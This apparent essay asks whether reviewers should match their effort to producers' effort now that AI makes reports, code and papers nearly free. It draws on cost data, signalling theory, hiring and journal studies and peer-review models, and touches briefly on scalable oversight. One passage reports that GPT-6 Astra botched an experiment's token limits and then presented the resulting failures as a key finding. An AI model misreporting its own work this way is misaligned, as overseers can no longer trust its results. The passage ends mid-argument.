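# Matching review effort to production effort when producing work costs almost nothing

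## Producers, evaluators and what each side spends

Journal referees, maintainers of software projects, content moderators and engineers who supervise AI systems all decide whether work that someone else made is good enough to accept. Many of them follow a mostly unwritten rule, called the *matching norm* here, that a reviewer should spend effort on a work in proportion to the effort that went into making it. People defend the norm by arguing that it is fair to both sides, that effort is a sign of quality, and that the effort of producing work limits how much of it arrives. AI has now made a great deal of writing, code and research so easy to produce that reviewers who applied the norm strictly would read almost none of it, but they would never finish if they read all of it as carefully as before.

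The *producer* is whoever submits a work for others to judge, whether a person, an organisation, or a person running AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision). The *evaluator* is whoever must decide whether to accept the work, use it or act on it. *Production cost* is the producer's cost of making one more work, and *checking cost* is the evaluator's cost of finding out whether one work is sound. Production cost excludes the years a producer may have spent learning a subject and the billions an AI company may have spent training a model, because neither increases when the producer makes another work.

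### A 20-page report

Suppose a consultant writes a 20-page report on whether a town should replace its water pipes, and a town official has to decide whether to rely on it. Before AI, the consultant took about 80 working hours to write the report and the official took about four to check it, so the producer spent 20 times as long as the evaluator. One official doing nothing else could have kept up with 20 such consultants. No town needed a policy for matching review to production, because reports took so long to write that few were waiting to be checked.

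Now the consultant gives the data to an AI model, writes some instructions and skims the result, all within an hour. The official still needs four hours to check it. In the two weeks that one report used to take, the consultant can produce 80. Checking them would take 320 hours, or four officials working full time for those two weeks. No town wants 80 reports on its pipes, but a town could receive that many if 80 consultants each sent reports to the same 80 towns.

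The evaluator spends the half day on tasks like those that *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) lists for scientific papers. The evaluator has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. A knowledgeable reader can often tell from a summary whether a result is new and important, but finding out whether it is true requires following the whole chain of reasoning. Ma argues that this is often where the effort of checking accumulates.

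The author works out the argument once, but each evaluator has to reconstruct it separately. If the mayor, the opposition and the local newspaper all want to know whether the pipe report is sound, each has to spend half a day checking it, unless they trust one another's reading.

Half a day may also be too little time to review a report that a model wrote. Ma lists faults that reviewers once seldom met but now have to look for, such as references to works that do not exist and code that does not do what the text describes. Reviewers may also find it harder to get their questions answered. Someone who spent two weeks on the pipes can explain over the telephone why page 12 assumes that they last 40 years, but someone who spent an hour may have no idea, because the model wrote the prose and nobody worked out the argument.

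Checking time also depends partly on how deeply the evaluator chooses to review. Achim's (2026) economic model of peer review, in *The Verification Bottleneck*, separates the depth of a review from the reviewer time it takes. Four hours might be enough to compare the report's conclusions with its evidence, but not nearly enough to redo the calculations. The time also depends on the report's scope, so a broad report can take longer to check than a narrow one even if the reviewer goes less deep. A producer can let the report grow to 60 pages with almost no extra effort, but this increases the checking time for everyone who receives it.

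### Hours, money and computing

"Effort" can mean human hours, money or computing. For most of history, people had little reason to separate them. The consultant's 80 hours cost $4,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, and the work required no computing beyond a word processor.

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of a word. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By OpenAI's rule of thumb, which the investment firm BOND repeats, 100 tokens make about 75 words. The finished text of a 20-page, 10,000-word report is therefore about 13,300 tokens and costs about 53 cents. If the model first read a million tokens of background documents and wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning,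 that would add $12.

Either way, the consultant's own hour, at $50, has replaced the machine as the main expense. The official's four hours cost $200 at the same wage, so the evaluator now spends about three times as much as the producer, whereas the producer once spent 20 times as much as the evaluator. If the producer skips that hour, they spend only cents or a few dollars, while the evaluator still spends $200.

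AI has therefore reduced both the hours that go into drafting and the money spent on those hours. The price of the computing needed for a given quality of work has also dropped steeply, but the amount of computing used for an average report has risen from almost nothing. A producer could leave 200 agents running overnight on the pipe question and truthfully say in the morning that an enormous amount of work had gone into the result, even though no person had read it. Whether that counts as effort under the matching norm depends on why people wanted effort to begin with.

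### How far production cost has fallen

The steepest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available. After two years the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter, which is still nearly fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

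Economists who study market prices find slower declines than Epoch AI does. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks list prices from February 2024 to October 2026 and controls statistically for capability, speed and other features. By that measure, the price of using a model fell by 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also finds a much slower fall, and no established fall in the price of a completed task, because newer models use more tokens before they answer.

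Much of the disagreement probably arises because the estimates consider different buyers. Somebody who always wants the best available model keeps paying for the newest one and runs it for longer, so the cost per task may hardly change. A buyer who only needs text good enough to submit can stay at a fixed level of quality and switch to whichever model reaches it most cheaply. This second buyer matters most to a swamped evaluator, and Epoch AI's method comes closer to measuring what that buyer pays. In the pipe example, the choice of estimate hardly matters any more, because a draft already costs only 53 cents while a check costs $200.

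Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seen the same change in its own software development. It reported in its share prospectus that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. According to the amended version of November, described in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Decoder reported that the company had put the increase at eightfold for the second quarter, and added that the real gain in productivity was unclear. The jump from eight to 45 within one quarter is so large that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The value of the code has surely not grown as much as its volume, but volume still matters for checking, because faulty and pointless code also takes time to read and no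 engineer reads 45 times faster than in 2024.

### What "nearly free" leaves out

An ordinary draft costs cents, but work at the edge of what AI can do still takes a great deal of computing. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to the question of whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, which had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or less than four days. That is 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent about a century. Measured in computing, this was one of the more laborious proofs in the history of mathematics.

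Deciding what to make and judging whether it came out right also still take effort. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because they would have rejected every one of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision if a person had handed it in. The models did better on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

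One of the mistakes shows why the human part is hard to drop. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This would have looked like an interesting result to anyone who read only the write-up. To catch the error, someone had to go back to the set-up and ask why so many answers were missing.

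The set of tasks that need a person keeps changing. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees.

A careful producer checks the model's output before sending it on. Achim cites a survey in which 46 percent of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In many kinds of production, checking takes more human effort than any other remaining step, and it is also the easiest to skip. The pipe report looks the same whether the consultant reads it closely or forwards it unread, but if it is forwarded unread, the official is the first person to read it properly.

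### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI work when there is too much of it, or it is too hard, for them to check directly. These are separate problems. A team may understand every line its coding agents write but not have time to read them all, or it may have a month to check a single proof but lack the mathematics to follow it. Review effort grows with both the number of works and their difficulty, and a hard enough work can require more effort than the evaluator could ever give.

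Overseers of AI systems face the same imbalance as journals and software projects. Skilled human attention grows slowly, while producers can increase output by paying for more computing. Scientific publishers already report submissions rising by around a fifth or more in a year. Overseers have an advantage over journal editors because they usually control the producer. They can demand records of how an agent worked, make it redo the task, or tell it to produce less.

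AI companies that use their models to build better models also have a stronger reason than journal editors to want the work, so it is harder for them to turn it away. A journal can survive closing submissions for a month, but these companies fall behind whenever they pause to review. Anthropic told investors in the same prospectus, Europa Press reports, that progress might speed up faster than the company could measure it, because the data on its own pace arrive late. It added that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build successive models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that became technically possible.

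## The norm of matching effort with effort

People who appeal to the matching norm mean at least three different things by it. Let *e* be the hours of effort a producer spent on a work and *r* the hours an evaluator spends reviewing it.

Under the *proportional rule*, review effort (r) is a fixed fraction (k) of production effort (e), so r = k × e. The official in the pipe example followed it with a k of 1/20, spending four hours on a report that took 80. Under the *reviewer's ceiling*, an evaluator never has to spend more effort on a work than its producer did, but may spend less (r ≤ e). The *producer's floor* forbids submitting a work unless its producer has spent more effort on it than the reader will have to (e > r).

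| | Consultant spent 80 hours | Consultant spent 1 hour | Nobody spent any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule (k = 1/20) | 4 hours of review | 3 minutes | None |
| Reviewer's ceiling | Up to 80 hours | Up to 1 hour | None |
| Producer's floor (a check takes 4 hours) | May submit | Should not submit | Should not submit |

The ceiling and the floor make the same comparison, but the ceiling applies to evaluators and the floor to producers. If every producer kept to the floor, no evaluator would reach the ceiling. Only the proportional rule can require an evaluator to do more, because it entitles a producer who works twice as long to twice as much review. All three rules compare the producer's effort with that of a single reader, so a report that took 80 hours passes the floor even if one official in each of 80 towns spends four hours reading it, for a total of 320 hours.

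### Who holds which version

The computer company Oxide includes a form of the producer's floor in RFD 576, its published guidelines on AI. The guidelines describe a "social contract" in which readers presume that the writer has done more intellectual work than they will. Readers therefore have a reason to struggle with a hard passage, because they can assume the writer understood it. Readers of AI-generated prose can't assume this, because the person who sent it may not have read it. Oxide is less worried about obvious mistakes, which readers soon discard, than about passages that keep readers searching for an idea that isn't there.

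Oxide makes an exception to the contract for what it calls operational writing, such as system documentation. Staff may generate it with AI because people read it for correctness and don't mind who wrote it, but the staff member remains responsible for verifying it. Engineers also have to review AI-generated code themselves before they ask a colleague to.

Cantrill (2026), who wrote the guidelines, argues in *The revolt of the reader* that readers shouldn't have to labour over a sentence that the writer did not work to create. By this standard, reviewers shouldn't have to put more effort into reviewing a piece of work than went into producing it. Cantrill cites a survey by Cynthia Dunlop in which 78 percent of 668 developers said they stop reading immediately when they detect AI writing, and 71 percent said they avoid the author afterwards. People with strong feelings on the subject were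 probably more likely to answer, but Cantrill replies that such people are also the most likely to recommend writing to others.

The norm also circulates as a slogan, "ai;dr", modelled on "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read). Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, describes how it spread in February 2026 after a developer's blog post reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News. The developer argued that nobody needs to put effort into reading what its author put no effort into writing. The historian Forsyth (2026), in *If you can't be bothered writing it*, takes the same view after listing the journals, magazines and newsletters that already take more time to read than anyone has.

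Furze's essay *The Effort Economy of Slop* takes up a definition of "slop" as anything that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. Furze adds that in most human communication the producer does more of the work, as when a writer revises a sentence six times and the reader benefits.

The proportional rule is harder to find in print, perhaps because reviewers follow it without stating it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who review code. It describes code review as an implicit contract in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give scarce attention in return. Visible human effort was one factor in whether reviewers mentored a contributor, audited the change or rejected it. But the respondents did not reject changes merely because an AI wrote them. They wanted a limited scope,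 reasons that fitted the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. A contributor can provide much of this in less time than it takes to write the code by hand, so these reviewers are not quite rewarding effort.

In its 2025 policy, LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, asked authors who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish that post in four minutes, a fifth of the author's time. That margin disappears if the reader also has to check the text. For the 10,000-word pipe report, the rule would require the consultant to spend 200 minutes, which is far more than the 40 minutes it takes to read the report but less than the 240 minutes the official needs to check it.

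### Does a reader owe unearned attention?

The fairness argument for the norm holds that attention is scarce, so an evaluator who gives it to someone's work is making a gift. A person who asks for a gift should offer something comparable in return, and the producer offers the effort that went into the work. A producer who made no effort has offered nothing, so the evaluator owes them no attention.

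The idea of a gift fits some evaluators much better than others. Nobody has a right to Forsyth's evenings. The town, however, pays its official to check reports, and the official owes that check to the people who will drink the water, even if the consultant has been lazy and forfeited their own claim to a careful reading. Journal referees fall in between, since they usually work unpaid but have agreed to review.

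The meaning of "comparable" is also unclear. The return could match what the giver put into the gift or what the gift is worth to the recipient. Most readers seem to care about its worth to the recipient. If a note that took ten minutes to write saves the official a week, the official gains a lot from the exchange.

The producer's effort affects the reader only through the work. Six revisions make a sentence easier to read, but ten hours spent choosing a typeface probably do nothing for the official. In *The unwritten and the unread*, Sag discusses a paper in which the law professor John McGinnis makes this point about scholarship. McGinnis argues that unaided labour is a means to better understanding, and that scholars do not improve an article merely by making it harder to produce. Sag thinks the value of effort depends on the context. In a personal letter, for example, effort matters in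 itself because the time the writer spent is part of what the letter communicates. The matching norm seems right for letters, but it seems less suited to a report on water pipes, because few people read one to find out whether the consultant cares about them.

A fairness argument doesn't need the idea of a gift. In *AI Workslop*, de Fine Licht (2026) considers AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance a task requires. If an employee saves 30 minutes by passing on largely unchecked output, and a colleague then needs an hour to correct it, the time saved doesn't justify passing it on. De Fine Licht argues that even if the two amounts of time were equal, the reason not to harm someone would generally outweigh the reason to gain an equal benefit. Producing such work is wrong when it imposes a substantial burden that the producer could reasonably have prevented and that would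 not have arisen anyway.

On this account, low effort is not wrong in itself. Bad output also does not prove low effort, since an overworked employee may have tried hard with a tool they did not know how to check. De Fine Licht reports a survey by Liebscher and colleagues in which 37.6 percent of American full-time desk workers had received AI-generated work of this kind in the previous month. These workers estimated that it took up about 3.3 hours of their time a month.

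Suppose the pipe report cites a nonexistent survey, and officials in 80 towns each spend ten minutes looking for it. Together they lose over 13 hours, which the consultant could have saved them by checking the citation once. The consultant has a duty to check because of the time the officials would otherwise lose, and that duty would be just as strong if the rest of the report had taken 80 hours to write.

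### Hard cases

A retired engineer takes five minutes to skim the pipe report and tell the official that it counts the same reservoir twice. The official needs an hour to check this. The proportional rule would allow 15 seconds for the note, the reviewer's ceiling would allow at most five minutes, and the producer's floor would have barred the engineer from sending it. All three results are plainly wrong, because the note could determine whether the town spends millions. Counting the engineer's 30 years of experience as effort would not fix the norm, because the engineer could then claim the same 30 years for each of a hundred careless notes.

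The opposite case, a laboured but worthless book, is a problem only for the proportional rule. If k is 1/20, someone who spends ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, on a method for squaring the circle with ruler and compass would be entitled to 1,000 hours of review. Mathematicians have known since 1882 that no such method exists, so they can reject the book in a minute, and the ceiling allows them to.

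Ghostwriting raises the question of whose effort counts. Budd (2026), in *If you can't be bothered to write it*, answers the slogan with the example of Barack Obama, who did not write most of his own speeches. Obama supplied the argument, structure and tone, the speechwriter Ben Rhodes drafted the speech, and Obama reworked it until it sounded like him. Few people would call that a reason not to listen. Budd, who has mild dyslexia and no longer has colleagues to edit drafts, dictates ideas to ChatGPT and revises the result, sometimes over dozens of exchanges. This takes a few hours, where it might once have taken days. Budd suspects that the slogan mostly protects people who can afford staff.

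The comparison with ghostwriting is a good argument against a rule based on how many hours the author spent, but a weaker one against a rule that somebody must understand the text. Rhodes presumably understood every line of his drafts and could explain them, whereas if a person forwards a model's first attempt, there may be nobody who can. Some readers also object to ghostwriting itself. One commenter on Forsyth's essay calls ghostwritten celebrity memoirs a fraud on buyers who believe the celebrity wrote them.

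An author working in a second language might need 120 hours for a report that a native speaker writes in 80. A rule that sets review time in proportion to writing time would then give the same analysis six hours of review instead of four, because the author found the grammar hard. If a model corrects the English and the author finishes in 60 hours, the review drops to three hours, although the analysis is still the same. Oxide can be strict about AI prose partly because, as it acknowledges, it hires people who write well, whereas forums and town councils rarely choose contributors for their writing.

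OpenAI's agents spent 880,000 agent-hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, working almost without human help. If only human time counts, the proportional rule could leave mathematicians very little time to examine the solution. If the agents' time counts, the rule requires 44,000 hours of review, and any producer can get more attention by running more agents. Mathematicians' wish to know the answer was a better reason to examine the proof than either count of hours.

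### Answering for a text

Another argument for the norm concerns accountability. TsviBT (2025) points out in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that people cannot verify most of what they read and have to rely on whoever asserts it. That person risks some reputation on the claim, has reasons for it and can answer questions about it. Readers remember who turned out to be right and adjust their trust accordingly. Someone who publishes a model's text as their own gives readers little of this, since they may not believe the text or be able to explain it.

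TsviBT considers three cases where someone might want to post AI-generated text. If the text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, the poster doesn't know that it is true. If the poster has investigated it thoroughly, they could write something better themselves. If the text contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second claim is doubtful because a person can understand a subject well and still write about it slowly or badly, especially in a foreign language.

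LessWrong adopted much of this reasoning when it changed its policy in March 2026. The moderators conceded that the old policy had in practice banned AI writing, because it also forbade the typical style of an AI assistant, and that they had enforced it very inconsistently against established users. The new policy sets no minimum time. Authors must put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block, and software rejects a post if the rest scores too high on an AI detector. Light editing, AI-assisted research and code are exempt. A later note on LessWrong bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

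The AI researcher Neel Nanda asked how the policy would treat posts that began as dictation. Nanda dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini model write it up in Nanda's style, and edits the result, often only lightly. The moderators found nothing wrong with four posts Nanda offered as examples. One moderator explained that such a post is fine if the author doesn't have to worry about being asked about a claim and admitting they never endorsed it.

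That condition doesn't depend on the number of hours worked. The retired engineer meets it after five minutes because the engineer can say which reservoir the report counts twice, while an author who spends three hours polishing a model's prose may still fail it. Understanding does take time. A consultant who wants to answer for a 10,000-word report that a model wrote may have to check it about as closely as the official will, which would take another four hours. But that time depends on how hard the report is and how much the consultant already knows about pipes, so an expert could finish faster.

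TsviBT wants authors not only to be accountable but also to choose their own words and emphasis, because those choices show how they think. Readers lose this when a writer merely approves a model's sentences. Forsyth likewise reads a long history of capitalism more for its author's view of the subject than for information. This is a good reason to want people to write essays and histories, but a much weaker reason to reject an accurate report on pipes. It doesn't justify a minimum number of hours for either.

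Software projects have also moved towards making a person responsible for work done with AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 percent required human involvement.

However, promising to answer for a text takes as little effort as producing it. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, had relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Its moderators then saw low-effort AI posts that opened by claiming the author had substantially edited and endorsed them, and in July 2026 they decided to try labelling posts automatically with a detector. Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that people, including some of the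 forum's most highly rated users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true.

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text, which is a poor guide to whether anyone can take responsibility for it. They may flag a model's draft that its author has checked carefully and understands line by line, yet pass nonsense that someone typed carelessly. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern proposes instead that people must improve AI-written text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of a model's output. A moderator could apply this test without knowing how long the author took, but would have to judge whether the text is good, and the norm was supposed to limit that work.

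### When production effort approaches zero

As e falls towards zero, the review prescribed by r = k × e falls with it, and so does the reviewer's ceiling. The official could restore the four hours by raising k. A report that took an hour to produce would need a k of 4, and one that took a minute would need a k of 240. In general, k would have to equal 4/e, which makes r four hours however long the report took to produce. The official would then no longer be matching effort with effort, and would again need 320 hours to check 80 reports.

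Reviewers who ignore all work that took no human effort will also miss some that is valuable. The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog define slop partly by how little effort went into it and how much it burdens recipients. Sag notes that they nevertheless defend automatic reports of earth tremors, which take no human effort to generate and take time to evaluate, but can improve earth science.

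Other effortless work is dangerous. Suppose an AI agent takes a few seconds to rewrite the software that controls how much chlorine goes into a town's water. The engineer in charge may conclude that, because nobody worked on the change, there is nobody to whom they owe a reading of it, but they still have to install or refuse it. A blog reader can close the page and lose very little, but an overseer who refuses every change unread loses the agents' good work, and one who installs every change unread will eventually install a serious fault.

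The producer's floor would remove this choice, because the producer would never submit the work. But it would also stop the tremor reports. A consultant could also satisfy the floor by wasting five hours on the report, and the official could not tell those hours from useful ones.

The official therefore cannot use fairness to decide which of the 80 reports to open. People also defend the matching norm because effort is evidence that a work is good and because the need for effort limits how much work arrives.

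## Effort as evidence that a work is good

The official with 80 pipe reports still has to choose which to open. The official could start with those that took the most work, assuming that consultants who know their subject work harder on a report than consultants who don't. If that assumption holds, reviewers who follow the matching norm spend the most time on the reports that most deserve it, and this reason for following the norm doesn't depend on what readers owe writers. But effort is evidence of quality only under certain conditions, and AI often removes them.

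### What makes effort a signal

A *costly signal* is an action that shows quality because it is harder for weak producers than for strong ones. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as the main example. An employer may sensibly prefer graduates even if a degree teaches nothing useful, as long as weaker students find one too laborious to get. For this to work, being taken for a strong producer must be worth the effort of the signal to strong producers but not to weak ones.

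Suppose an application tailored to a particular job takes a strong candidate one hour and a weak candidate five, because the weak one first has to find out what the job involves. At $50 an hour, the application costs the strong candidate $50 and the weak one $250. If passing for a strong candidate is worth $150, only the strong candidate will write one. The employer can then infer that anyone who sends a tailored application is strong, even without learning anything from the text. If passing for a strong candidate were worth $300, both would write one, and the employer could no longer make that inference, with or without AI.

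Now suppose an AI model can tailor the application for either candidate in one minute, which costs the candidate 83 cents of time. Both send a tailored application, and the employer can't tell the candidates apart. Asking for a longer application doesn't help, because each extra page costs both candidates the same.

AI might instead speed up both candidates sixtyfold, so that the strong one needs one minute and the weak one five. Both would still apply, since even the weak candidate's five minutes would cost only $4.17, much less than $150. The employer could restore the signal by demanding a little over 36 times as much tailoring, but would then have to read it all. That much tailoring would cost the weak candidate more than $150 and the strong one about $30.

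### The effort heuristic

People also rate the same work more highly when they believe it took longer to make, which psychologists call the *effort heuristic*. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge a poem, paintings and a suit of armour, and varied how long they said each had taken. People gave higher ratings when the stated time was longer.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. Their results supported the original finding for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. The effect is probably real for some kinds of work, but less dependable than the original experiments suggested.

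People can also overrate their own work because they put effort into it. *Work More, Then Feel More* reports an experiment in which 35 people wrote advertising slogans under conditions that demanded either high or low effort. Those who had worked harder rated their slogans at 4.84 on average, against 3.95 for the others. But 24 independent judges, using a seven-point scale, gave the two sets of slogans 2.54 and 2.48, and the difference was not significant. Reviewers who matched their effort to that of the writers would have spent more time on slogans that were no better.

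The heuristic is often reasonable. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that the value of a painting or a scientific paper is hard to judge directly, and that things people have worked on longer are usually better, other things being equal. But the heuristic depends on what the reader believes about effort, and a producer can easily encourage that belief by writing "this report took 80 hours" on the cover. A costly signal doesn't rely on the producer's word, because the work itself would have taken a weak producer too much effort or money to make.

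### Job applications

The most detailed evidence that AI has weakened such a signal comes from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application consisted of the price the worker asked for and a short written proposal.

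Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade the proposals on nine criteria. Five of them concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task, and these counted double. A proposal that was nearly a copy of another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The website's click records showed that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers took about a minute and a half on average between opening a post and applying, so even a very small effort was apparently enough to make the signal informative.

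In that period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. Employers paid for tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found no evidence that they paid for clear English or a professional tone. The same worker's proposals scored higher when they spent longer writing them. Workers who spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

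By spring 2024, an improvement of one standard deviation in a proposal was worth only $14.85. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that workers spent longer on scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so proposals had not all become alike, but the scores no longer predicted which workers would earn five stars.

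The time a worker spent still predicted five-star work almost as strongly as before, so effort was still evidence of quality, but employers could no longer infer effort from the text. This result is somewhat uncertain because it rests on 1,659 hires and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price. Employers as a group were better off by less than 1 percent because they paid lower wages. The simulation probably overstates the change so far, since real employers still paid something for a tailored proposal.

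Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same website in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) and also found that cover letters had become less informative. Employers gave more weight to work histories instead. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall wages or the rate at which workers and employers matched had changed, but they warn that less informative letters could do more harm in markets where employers have no such substitute.

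### Scientific manuscripts

Among AI-assisted scientific papers, one sign of quality has reversed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2026) compared the complexity of the writing in preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) with whether the papers were later published. It measured complexity with the Flesch score, which rates text as easier to read when its words and sentences are shorter. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Two other measures showed the same reversal.

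An editor who still takes sophisticated prose as a good sign will therefore favour the wrong AI-assisted papers. An editor could instead treat it as a bad sign in those papers, but would first have to identify them. The number of papers affected is also growing. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers who adopt AI produce 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts, depending on their field and background.

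The management journal *Organization Science* has reported how its editors handled AI-assisted papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector called Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 papers submitted from January 2021 onward. The table shows what happened to those submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
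|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use did no visible harm, and the small advantage of the 15–30 percent group could easily be due to chance. Papers with heavy use did much worse, though the 3.2 percent may rise somewhat. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers that editors sent to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because many were recent and still under review.

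Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the editors recognised the writing as AI-generated. The editors seem to have rejected these papers because they judged them weak. Papers with more AI writing were also harder to read, but that did not explain all the difference. In comparisons of papers by the same authors, the degree of AI use no longer made a significant difference to the decision. This suggests that authors who rely heavily on AI tend to submit weaker papers anyway, although few authors may have submitted enough papers for a precise comparison.

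The two studies seem to conflict on writing that people do themselves. Gartenberg and colleagues found that editors at *Organization Science* were less likely to reject readable papers, even after controlling for AI use, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues found that human-written papers did better when they were harder to read. This may be because fields reward different things. In both studies, difficult prose was a bad sign in heavily AI-written papers.

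The editors could still recognise weak papers, but only by reading them. A signal that took effort to produce would have saved them some of that reading by discouraging weak authors from submitting or by making their papers easy to spot.

### How careful producers respond

Producers have less reason to be careful when evaluators can't see who has been careful. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models an author who divides effort between getting a result right and making it look good. Reviewers properly check a fraction *q* of papers and judge the rest by appearances. The author keeps working on getting the result right until the benefit of a little more such work falls to (1 − *q*) × γ, where γ is the return on improving appearances. AI can raise this threshold by producing so many papers that *q* falls, and by providing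 writing tools that increase γ. If the threshold gets high enough, the author puts no effort into getting the result right.

A journal might not notice for some time that authors had begun to neglect the truth, because the correlation between review scores and papers' true value could still look respectable. You et al. give a formula for this correlation, where 1 would be perfect. If reviewers' errors vary as much as true quality does, and reviewers properly check half the papers, the formula gives 0.89. The formula treats every score as an average of careful and superficial judgment. If each paper gets one or the other, as their description of the model implies, the correlation is 0.82.

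Evaluators may also stop checking because it isn't worth the cost. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026), a check is worthwhile only if its reliability, multiplied by the difference in value between careful and careless work, at least equals its cost. Suppose a careful memo is worth $250 to the official and a careless one $100. Even a perfectly reliable check that costs $200 isn't worthwhile, because it can gain the official at most $150.

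The official would then pay the same price for every memo. If one memo in five is careful, that price is $130, the average value of a memo. A careful memo that costs $140 to write loses money at that price, while a careless one that costs $1 makes a large profit. The careful writers leave, and the price falls to $100. The town is worse off, because each careful memo was worth $110 more than it cost, compared with $99 for a careless one. If careful memos had cost $200, the town would have been better off with the careless ones, so Cao's mechanism doesn't always do harm.

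Cao cites a report that examined 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, and found fabricated citations in at least 50 of them, although three to five experts had reviewed each one. The reviewers could have looked up every reference but evidently had not.

### Demanding more work from producers

When work becomes easy to produce, an evaluator could respond by asking for more of it, like the employer who demands 36 times as much tailoring. Achim examines this response in the peer review model mentioned earlier. Researchers know how good their own projects are, but the editor sees only each project's *scope*, its breadth and ambition. The editor first announces how deeply reviewers will examine projects of each scope. Researchers then choose their scope, and they want deep review because it establishes the value of their work.

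The editor would like to give strong projects deeper review than weak ones. To get it, a weak researcher could imitate a strong one by submitting a broader project. The weak researcher refrains as long as

gain from the strong project's review ≤ extra cost of drafting the broader project.

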